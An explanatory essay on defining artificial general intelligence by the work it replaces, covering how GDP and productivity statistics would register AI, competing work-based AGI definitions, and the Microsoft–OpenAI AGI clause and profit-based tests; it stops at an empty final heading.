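# Defining AGI by the work it replaces, and testing for it in the growth statistics

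## What do GDP and productivity measure, and where would AI appear in them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad ability at about the human level or above, but the exact meaning is disputed. Some definitions are based on what a system can do, and others on its effect on paid work and economic output. Under the growth test, which is of the second kind, real AGI would produce sharply higher growth in GDP or productivity, so without such growth there is no AGI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed a version of this test in February 2025. How good the test is depends a lot on what GDP and productivity count.

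### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. It counts a loaf of bread that a household buys, but doesn't separately count the flour that the baker bought to make it, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the American figure.

Nominal GDP uses the prices of the period in question, so it goes up when prices go up, even if nobody makes anything more. Real GDP takes the inflation out. Say a bakery sells 100 loaves at $2 one year and 102 loaves at $2.10 the next. Its nominal sales go from $200 to $214.20, a rise of about 7%, while its real output is up 2%. The growth test is about real growth. (BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, so a rise of 0.5% over three months comes out as roughly 2%.)

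GDP and productivity statistics have no separate line for AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) approximate its contribution by adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. They acknowledge that the result is rough, since the equipment figures, for example, include ordinary office computers.

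How a purchase of AI affects GDP depends on who buys it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give hypothetical cases. Somebody who pays for a personal ChatGPT subscription adds to consumption. If OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud, that adds to investment, because national statisticians treat research and development as investment. A foreign firm that rents Google's computers in an American data centre adds to US exports. But when a car maker buys AI services to run its production line, the purchase is an intermediate input, like the baker's flour, and adds nothing to GDP directly. It affects GDP only if the car maker then makes more or better cars, or makes the same cars with fewer people and machines, which can then produce something else.

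The car maker is the important case for the growth test, because most of the buyers of a system that does the work of office staff would be firms, and their purchases would not count in GDP as final sales. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share of AI services currently goes to final users, since firms outside the AI industry are still early in adopting AI. They know of no data on the actual split.

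GDP also subtracts imports. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Mexico, the purchase adds $1 million to investment and $1 million to imports, so its net effect on GDP is zero. The effect is large for AI because so much of the hardware comes from abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting technology imports, and almost 0.3 of a point after subtracting them. A year later, net imports of computers and parts took 0.45 of a point off growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

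Even the domestic part of this spending is poor evidence about what AI can do. Building a data centre raises GDP during construction, whether or not its computers ever do anything useful. AI arrives in the accounts as spending first, as Carpinelli and colleagues put it, and any gains in productivity come later, after firms have changed how they work. A test based on GDP growth alone could therefore mistake a construction boom for evidence of AGI, which is a good reason to look at productivity as well.

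### Two kinds of productivity

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity compares real output with all the inputs that statisticians can measure, capital as well as labour. (Capital here means equipment, buildings, software and the like, not money in the bank.)

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics explainer *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people, who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's firm digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so the two firms have the same total factor productivity, which counts equipment as well as labour. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day. His total factor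 productivity is 50% higher than Bob's, perhaps because he has better managers or more skilled excavator drivers.

AI could raise output per hour in either way. Servers and software are capital, so a firm that gives its staff more of them is doing what Bob did. Its output per hour rises, but its total factor productivity doesn't have to. If an AI system finds a better way to run the business, so that the same staff and equipment produce more, the firm is doing what Carlos did. The two are hard to tell apart in real data, and Soto and colleagues warn that economists may credit AI's gains to the wrong one.

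The standard way of separating them is growth accounting, which goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. The method, as set out in BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, starts from an equation in which output equals a technology term multiplied by some function of capital and labour. Turned into growth rates, the equation becomes:

*output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + total factor productivity growth*

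The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. Suppose capital's share is 0.35 and labour's is 0.65, and that in one year capital grows by 3%, labour by 0.5% and output by 2.4%. Capital then accounts for 0.35 × 3, or 1.05 percentage points of the growth in output, and labour for 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The remainder, about 1.0 percentage point, is the growth in total factor productivity.

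The same numbers also give labour productivity. If labour is measured only in hours, output per hour grew by 2.4 − 0.5, or 1.9%. A little over half of that growth came from total factor productivity. The rest, about 0.9 percentage points, came from each worker having more capital to work with, which economists call capital deepening.

These made-up numbers are close to real ones. BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that in American private business outside farming, output rose by 2.6%, capital by 2.7%, labour by 1.1% and total factor productivity by 0.8%. The labour figure is adjusted for a more skilled and experienced workforce. Hours alone rose by 0.4%, so labour productivity grew by 2.2%.

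Statisticians don't observe total factor productivity directly. It is what remains after the subtraction, so it includes anything they failed to measure, along with economies of scale and good management. A jump in it would be consistent with powerful AI but wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. The subtraction also assumes that inputs earn what they add to output, as they would under perfect competition, and that doubling every input doubles output. The first assumption looks doubtful in the AI industry itself, where Carpinelli and colleagues describe hardware markets with a handful of firms and high profit margins. The income shares used in the subtraction can also change. If machines took over a large part of paid work, capital's share would probably rise, and the subtraction would then attribute more output growth to the same growth in capital.

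BLS's main productivity figures also exclude general government, households and the non-profits that serve them, because BEA estimates their output largely from what they pay their staff. By that method, a tax office's measured productivity would barely rise even if new software let the same staff process more returns.

Soto and colleagues expect a real effect to appear first in the sectors whose work is most exposed to AI, such as information, finance and professional services. If output per hour there began to grow faster than in construction or hotels, that would be an early sign. It would be weak evidence on its own, since productivity in the two groups might have diverged without AI.

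### Growth rates and levels

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in output. Dividing 70 by the annual growth rate in per cent gives roughly the number of years output takes to double, which is about 35 years at 2% and about 7 years at 10%.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
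| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

For comparison, labour productivity in the United States has grown by just over 2% a year since 1947, according to BLS.

Because of this compounding, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to think in levels before rates, first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Someone who starts from the rate can easily say "10%" without noticing that it means an economy more than four times as large by the early 2040s.

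Moll and Imas themselves qualify this advice by pointing out that growth wouldn't jump to its new rate overnight. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% over the remaining ten for output to double on time. The slow start would make later growth look more dramatic, even though output would end up the same.

Moll and Imas think double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. They bet that most people would arrive at lower growth rates through their exercise than if asked for a rate directly, which seems plausible. But the lower answer isn't necessarily better, because people's sense of how rich a country can get in 15 years comes from a world that grew at around 2%, and whether AI would break that pattern is in dispute. The conversion is still worth doing, at least to see what a forecast implies.

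### From ability to use to output

AI would raise economic growth in three steps. A system becomes able to do a task, firms use it for that task, and total output rises. Soto and colleagues arrange their indicators in much the same order, with falling costs alongside ability in the first step. Anyone who applies the growth test infers the first step from the last, concluding that there is no AGI because there is no extra output. This inference is sound only if firms would use a capable system and that use would raise total output.

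An AI system may be able to do a job and still not be used for it. For example, a system might assess written insurance claims as accurately as a clerk, but the insurer may not use it because the company's records are in an old database that the system can't access, and connecting the two would cost more than it would save.

Now suppose the company does pay for the connection. It uses the system every day, and assessments take minutes instead of days. But a payout also requires a surveyor to visit the house, and the company still has only six surveyors, so its output, measured in claims settled per month, is the same as last year.

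The company might then let half its clerks go. Labour productivity rises because the same number of claims now takes fewer hours, but total output stays the same, at least until the clerks find other work. The growth test could therefore give opposite results for this company depending on whether it is applied to GDP or to productivity.

Software development offers evidence of both breaks. The AI company Anthropic tracks the gap between ability and use with a measure it calls observed exposure, which counts the tasks that language models could in theory speed up and that people at work actually use them for in an automated way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, language models could speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but people were using them this way for only 33%. The true gap is presumably smaller,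 because the usage data cover only Anthropic's own model, Claude, and people also use other companies' systems. The 94% is also a judgement about what is feasible, not a record of tasks that a model has completed.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines the gap between AI use and output in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Coding activity, measured in saved changes to the code, rose by up to 180% with the most autonomous tools. The gains were smaller at later stages, with users of the tools starting 50% more projects and putting out 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's figures for the study. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps did not rise.

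Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the parts of the job that people still do, which now slow the rest, much as the surveyors do at the insurance company. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one input can replace the other. A value below one means each is hard to do without, and 0.25 is well below that. The estimate describes how teams worked with the tools of the time, so a system that could also review and release software might change it. The flat figure for app use reflects a different limit, the number of hours people have to spend on apps, which faster programming doesn't increase.

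## Which definitions of AGI rest on replacing human work, and what do they leave open?

People often define AGI as an AI system that can do most paid work, or one that can take an employee's place. These definitions suit a test based on growth statistics, because a system that could take over most paid work would presumably raise output a lot. But they differ on how much work and which work the system must be able to do, and on whether anyone has to be using it, so the same system could be an AGI under one definition and fall far short under another.

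### OpenAI's eleven words

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording goes back at least to April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the new Charter.

This phrase matters because OpenAI promises in the same document to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. AGI was also a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the Charter how anyone would check whether a system qualifies.

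"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step, but OpenAI doesn't say how much supervision is allowed. Human employees do their jobs even though managers choose their projects and check the results. AI companies have started to measure degrees of autonomy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale for AI research, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and cites Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of its work is at or above the fourth level, "AI collaborates". A system at that level may do a lot of valuable work, but it isn't obviously "highly autonomous".

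The next phrase, "outperform humans", could refer to the average worker or the best one, and to quality, speed or price. A translation program that makes a few more mistakes than a professional but costs a thousandth as much would be worse on quality, yet many customers would buy it for the price. Some research on AI and work uses a lower standard than outperforming anyone. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks. They project that language models will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030 if recent trends persist. Success here means "minimally sufficient quality", so a system could succeed at every task and still do worse work than the people alongside it.

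OpenAI's definition covers "economically valuable work" and makes no exception for physical jobs. Read literally, it requires machines that can lay bricks and bathe patients, which is probably not what most people imagine when an AI company talks about AGI.

OpenAI's Charter definition also uses the plural "systems". A translation program, a tax program and several thousand other specialised programs might together outperform people at most work, even if none could do anything outside its own field. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, describes a smaller hypothetical bundle of this kind and calls it a "Kludge AI". MIRI denies that it would have general intelligence, because it wouldn't necessarily cope with unfamiliar problems or apply what it learned in one field to another. A large enough bundle might still meet the Charter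 definition.

In a later statement of its plans, OpenAI also describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. A system could be smarter than humans in most ways and still be unable to do most paid work because it has no hands.

### Most of what?

The word "most" is also ambiguous, because it depends on which work is counted. Suppose that remote work, meaning work people can do from a computer at home, earns 40% of all wages in an imaginary economy. Physical work such as building, driving and cleaning earns 45%, and in-person care earns the other 15%. An AI system that can do 90% of the remote work, measured by wages, and nothing else can do work that earns 0.9 × 40%, or 36%, of all wages.

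This system comes close to replacing the remote worker, since it could do nine tenths of what employers pay remote staff to do. But it fails OpenAI's definition, because that work earns only 36% of all wages, well under half. A system that could do all remote work would also fail, at 40%. In a country where remote work earns 60% of wages, though, the original system would cover 54% and pass. The result therefore depends partly on which jobs people in a country do, as well as on the system's abilities.

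Researchers on automation often count tasks rather than wages, and many of them, including Mertens and colleagues, start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. Suppose a similar catalogue for the imaginary economy lists 1,000 tasks, and 600 of them are remote, because office jobs divide into more distinct tasks than cleaning jobs do. If the system can do 90% of the remote tasks, it can do 540 tasks, or 54% of the list. But if every remote job includes at least one task that the system can't do, it can't do any job from start to finish.

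| What one counts | Share the system can do | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for all work | 36% | No |
| Wages for remote work only | 90% | Yes |
| Tasks in the catalogue | 54% | Yes |
| Whole jobs | 0% | No |

The wage count is the most useful for the growth test, since wages are at least a rough guide to what work adds to output. A task count gives filling in a monthly form the same weight as the work that takes up the rest of the month. A count of whole jobs can understate how many workers an employer could let go, though it sounds closest to the ordinary sense of replacement. If ten clerks each have a tenth of their work left, one clerk might be able to do all of it, and the employer could let the other nine go.

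### Other definitions of the same kind

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed the "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The examples in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system without a body would fail. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes a passage in which Nilsson also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do.

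Later retellings are often less demanding. A 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* requires only that a machine perform "an economically important job" at least as well as humans do, so a program that did only bookkeeping could pass.

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 researchers that used both. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. For both definitions, respondents were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

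Respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are about 70 years apart, even though the two sound like nearly the same event, since an occupation seems to consist of tasks. In the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a gap, with high-level machine intelligence 45 years away and full automation of labour 122 years away.

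Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work, which is roughly their own field. Respondents may also have had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks, or may have read "automation" as adoption, despite the instruction. That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, the opposite of the survey's wording.

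Specialists gave answers decades apart depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. Perhaps they think an occupation involves more than the tasks on a list, such as deciding which task to do next. Whatever the explanation, this gap is awkward for anyone who wants to define AGI by work.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a different survey from 2019, gives a more exact definition. There, human-level machine intelligence means that machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them in 2019. This specifies what "most" means and which humans the machines must outperform. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records, sets a higher standard. Its AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical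 occupation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also leaves physical work aside. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company much as a new employee would, uses the same software as everybody else and works independently for weeks to finish a project. The "drop-in" part matters for the growth test because the insurer with the old database could give such a system the same screens as its clerks, though it would still be short of surveyors.

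In his interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks about a broader system, one that automates all cognitive labour, or "anything anybody can do on a computer". That includes the work of the best programmer and the best tax lawyer as well as that of the typical remote employee.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead used the term transformative AI for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This isn't strictly a definition of AGI, because a narrow system could qualify if it sped up science enough. Even a highly capable system would not qualify if nobody used it.

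| Definition | How much work | Physical work | Must it be cheaper? | Autonomy | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Included, read literally | Unspecified | "Highly autonomous" | Probably ability |
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs people ordinarily do, as a fraction | Included | Unspecified | Enough to automate the job | Ability |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Included | Yes | Unaided | Ability |
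| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Included | Yes | Unaided | Ability |
| Drop-in remote worker | A remote employee's job | Excluded | Unspecified | Like an employee's | Ability, with easy adoption |
| Patel's version | Anything anybody can do on a computer | Excluded | Unspecified | Enough to automate the work | Ambiguous |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Mostly excluded | Not in the short wording | Not in the short wording | Ability |
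| Transformative AI | No set amount | Not required | Unspecified | Not required | Use and its effects |

The system that covers 36% of wages in the imaginary economy meets almost none of the definitions in this table. It can't do most work or every task, and it can do only nine-tenths of what people do on computers. But if firms adopted it widely, it might well change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. A growth boom could therefore happen without any system that OpenAI or the survey researchers would call AGI.

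### The moving baseline

All the definitions except Karnofsky's compare machines with human work, and human work changes. Around 1800, most people in the United States and most other countries worked on the land. Tractors, combine harvesters and other farm machines later took over most of what those people did, including ploughing, sowing, reaping and threshing. If someone in 1800 had defined a "general machine" as one that outperforms people at most economically valuable work of the time, this machinery would come close to meeting the definition, although nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. It would fall short on autonomy, since somebody usually has to drive it.

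Measured against today's work, the same machines do very little. Food became cheap, farms needed fewer people, and the farmhands' descendants took jobs that hadn't existed before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that farm work earned 75% of wages in 1800 and machines later took over 90% of it. The machines would then do 67.5% of the original work, which is a majority. But if farming now makes up 3% of the economy, they do at most 3% of today's economically valuable work.

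The word "valuable" causes the difficulty. Automation tends to make the work it takes over cheaper, so that work counts for less in any measure based on money. If the baseline moves with the economy, machines can keep taking over work without ever reaching "most". If the baseline stays fixed, the definition goes out of date, and machines can meet it by doing work that hardly anyone still does for a living.

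Researchers who need a number usually fix the baseline, as the 2019 survey did by naming the year. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) measure AI's progress by the share of "today's cognitive work" that AI performs. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of that work by 2030, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The two figures can differ so much because AI also raises productivity in the model, and workers who lose their jobs can look for others.

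Nilsson thought many of today's jobs would probably disappear, "just as manufacturing buggy whips did" (quoted by MIRI). He therefore asked whether machines *could* automate the jobs, whether or not anybody had done so. This accounts for jobs that vanish but not for new ones.

When Patel asked Nadella whether AGI was a real thing, Nadella's main objection was that new jobs would appear. He argued that cognitive labour isn't static and that people shouldn't confuse knowledge work with the knowledge worker. For example, an AI agent could sort his email, which would leave him a higher-level job, such as reviewing the three drafts that needed him. Patel asked whether AI would get to that second job too, and Nadella said it might, but that there would be a third by then.

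AI companies themselves offer some evidence for his distinction. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in 2026. Agents were putting in most of the hours, and people still had work to do. (A day of agent effort needn't produce as much as a day of a researcher's, so the ratio doesn't give the agents' share of the results.)

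Patel replied to Nadella that horses can still go places cars can't, but nobody employs millions of horses, and he wondered whether the same could happen to people. Nadella answered that humans have valued cognitive labour in today's narrow sense for only about 200 years, and that powerful machines needn't take away everything else people can do.

The farm and horse examples lead to different conclusions because displaced farmhands could learn work that a tractor couldn't do, such as keeping accounts, while displaced horses had no other work to move to. People are in the farmhand's position as long as new work keeps appearing that they can do better or more cheaply than machines. Nadella's argument is strong against any definition that amounts to a list of today's tasks. It is weaker against Patel's, because a system that could do anything anybody can do on a computer could also review the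 three drafts and then do the third job. People might still keep that job because customers want a person or the law requires one.

Definitions of AGI that describe a worker account for changes in jobs better than definitions that list work. Employers hire people partly to do whatever needs doing next year, so an AI would have to learn new duties as the job changed to count as a drop-in remote worker.

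### Is work the right standard?

The main reason to define AGI by work is that people want to know whether machines will take their jobs, make the country richer or give a few companies a lot of power. A system's ability to do paid work bears on all of these more directly than its score on a puzzle. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, the head of a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents complains that the public tends to take rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take everybody's job.

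Jobs are also harder to cheat on than exams. Developers can train a system on thousands of old exam papers, but most jobs don't have an answer key, and customers complain when the work is bad. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, adds that human tests are meant to tell people apart, so they leave out abilities that everyone shares. A person who passes a law exam can presumably also remember what a client said last week, but an AI system that passes it may not be able to.

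This counts against MIRI's own plan for applying the employment test, because the plan would use exams rather than the work itself. MIRI proposed listing important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this would be a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all.

Davis also makes an argument in the opposite direction. A new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what the people in it did. Online shops, for example, removed the need for a cashier without anyone building a robot cashier. If AI has its biggest effects this way, its ability to fill existing jobs may be a poor guide to them. José Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, expects AI to transform work first, creating new tasks for people to do alone or share with machines. He would rather map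 tests and benchmarks onto a taxonomy of abilities.

The critics' best-known papers come from AI research. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) argues that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, whether or not it is deployed. Laws, ethical worries or public dislike could keep a capable system from being used, and it would be odd if a ban on AI lawyers changed whether a system was an AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) leaves work out of its definition altogether. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten equally weighted broad abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory.

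Defenders of work-based definitions can accept most of what Morris and colleagues want. Nilsson asked only for the ability to automate jobs, and AI Impacts told its survey respondents to consider whether automation was feasible. But it is hard to establish that a system can do a job without giving it the job. An employer has to let a new manager try the work to find out whether they can keep a difficult client happy for a year, or notice that the boss's instructions are wrong, and the same presumably goes for an AI system. A sensible compromise is to require real work on a small scale, enough to show what the system can do, without waiting for whole industries to adopt it.

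The clear advantage of Hendrycks and colleagues' approach is that it can show what a system lacks. A system that fails at a job might have a poor memory or poor reasoning, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Defenders of work-based definitions answer that separate abilities may not add up to a working employee, because a job requires many of them at once, on badly specified problems, for months. They can also point to earlier mistakes about which abilities matter. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Machines later beat the best players but couldn't do much else. Work-based definitions have a problem too, because machines such as the combine harvester can take over a great deal of human work without any general ability.

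For the growth test, whether a definition of AGI requires ability or actual use matters more than whether it refers to jobs or cognitive tests. If ability is enough, the test can miss a capable system that isn't yet widely used. When a definition requires AI to transform the economy, as Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI does, faster growth is almost part of the definition. The test could then reasonably show whether the transformation had happened, but not whether a system capable of causing it already existed.

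## Can profit or revenue stand in for AGI?

Some definitions and tests of AGI use earnings because money is much easier to count than ability. Under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until OpenAI built AGI. According to press reports, the companies for a time defined AGI as systems able to make about $100 billion in profit. Other people have suggested testing whether an AI can run a profitable business by itself, or whether AI companies earn close to what employers pay in wages.

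### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but didn't want to change its focus by building a product, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company could license any given technology but didn't have to. In the announcement he described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. He set no financial threshold and didn't explain who would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI.

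Until October 2025, only OpenAI had the power to declare AGI, according to Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI made that declaration.

The two companies made a further, unpublished agreement in 2023. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported the agreement's definition of AGI, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which came to about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially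 valuable work, much as in the Charter.

OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold looked a long way off. But the reported wording requires only the *ability* to generate the profits, and somebody has to judge whether OpenAI has that ability before the money arrives. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early because of one impressive model. It's less clear how much Microsoft stood to lose, because a source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

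In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Under the terms that OpenAI announced, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would end at verification. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI, so it now had less to lose from a declaration.

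The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies didn't reveal who would sit on the panel, what criteria the experts would use or what AGI meant. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the $100 billion threshold still applied. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August.

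In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for establishing it hadn't changed. The panel would still make the decision, with the same consequences.

Two months later they amended the deal. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap. OpenAI's announcement says these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under these terms, neither the licence nor the payments depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI.

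Willison and The Verge took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was. That is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI doesn't mention AGI in the announcement or say what happened to Microsoft's research rights.

OpenAI also gave AGI far less prominence in the new principles it published in April 2026 than in its 2018 Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift towards AI as a tool that is already changing work, education and administration.

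### What the $100 billion measured

The Charter definition was too vague for a contract, since the same system could pass or fail depending on whether a judge counted wages or tasks. OpenAI also stood to gain if a system was judged to be AGI, while Microsoft stood to gain if it wasn't. The companies needed a test that an accountant could check, and a sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work".

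But the $100 billion threshold came from OpenAI's promises to investors. At the time, OpenAI capped its investors' profits, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The earliest investors could receive $100 billion in total. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, the threshold would presumably have been $50 billion, and the same systems could have counted as AGI sooner.

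This makes sense as a way to share out money, since Microsoft would keep its rights until its investment had a chance to pay off in full. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine joked about OpenAI building a superintelligence, writing its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye".

Profit is a poor measure of an AI system's ability because it also depends on competition, prices and costs. In a hypothetical market, three rival companies each sell a system that can do everything an accountant on $60,000 a year does. Each system costs $2,000 a year to run, and the companies undercut one another until the price falls to $2,100 a year. A company that sells a million systems makes $100 a year on each, or $100 million, and would need 1,000 years to make $100 billion. Its customers save almost $58 billion a year.

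Suppose another company holds the patent on a program that can only check chip designs. If 10,000 customers can't work without it, each pays $1 million a year, and costs take up a tenth of that, the company makes $9 billion a year and its total profit passes $100 billion in the twelfth year. Microsoft itself made about $102 billion in profit without AGI in the year to June 2025.

The reported agreement would have excluded the chip program, because systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. But then the performance standard alone identifies AGI. A profit threshold can only exclude systems that meet that standard but earn too little, such as a very capable one that several companies sell cheaply.

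Profit also depends on accounting. The accounts Anthropic published in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public, show a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, $72.4 billion of this loss was a non-cash charge. It arose because Anthropic's shares had become more valuable, and investors held notes and other contracts convertible into them. The company's operating loss was only $693 million.

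Even operating profit can fall while revenue rises. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company was spending more on computing and earning less revenue per dollar spent on it. The loss doesn't show that its models had become less capable.

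### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In a 2023 article for MIT Technology Review, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft, proposed a much smaller money test as a modern replacement for the Turing test. Someone would give an AI system $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million within a few months by selling things online. The system would have to research what people want to buy, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price and market the result. People would step in only for things like legal approvals. Suleyman called a system that could pass the test "artificial capable intelligence", which he placed short of AGI.

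This test is attractive because it covers a long chain of work involving real suppliers and customers. It also measures what the system itself did, whereas a company's profit depends on thousands of employees and contracts.

Luck is a serious problem, though. A gambler who stakes $100,000 on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake has a one in ten chance of ending up with $1 million. If 100 systems each made such a bet, about ten would pass without any business sense. Suleyman's restriction to online retail rules out gambling, but new products also succeed or fail partly by chance. To make the test convincing, testers would have to run many attempts, report all of them, including the failures, and check that the system hadn't made its money by cheating customers.

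Competition can also change the result. The first AI that can spot an unmet demand and fill it within a week might make a large profit. Once thousands of sellers have the same AI, they will all spot the same demand and drive down the price, and few of them will multiply their money by ten. A system could therefore pass the test one year and fail it the next without having changed.

### Trillions in wages

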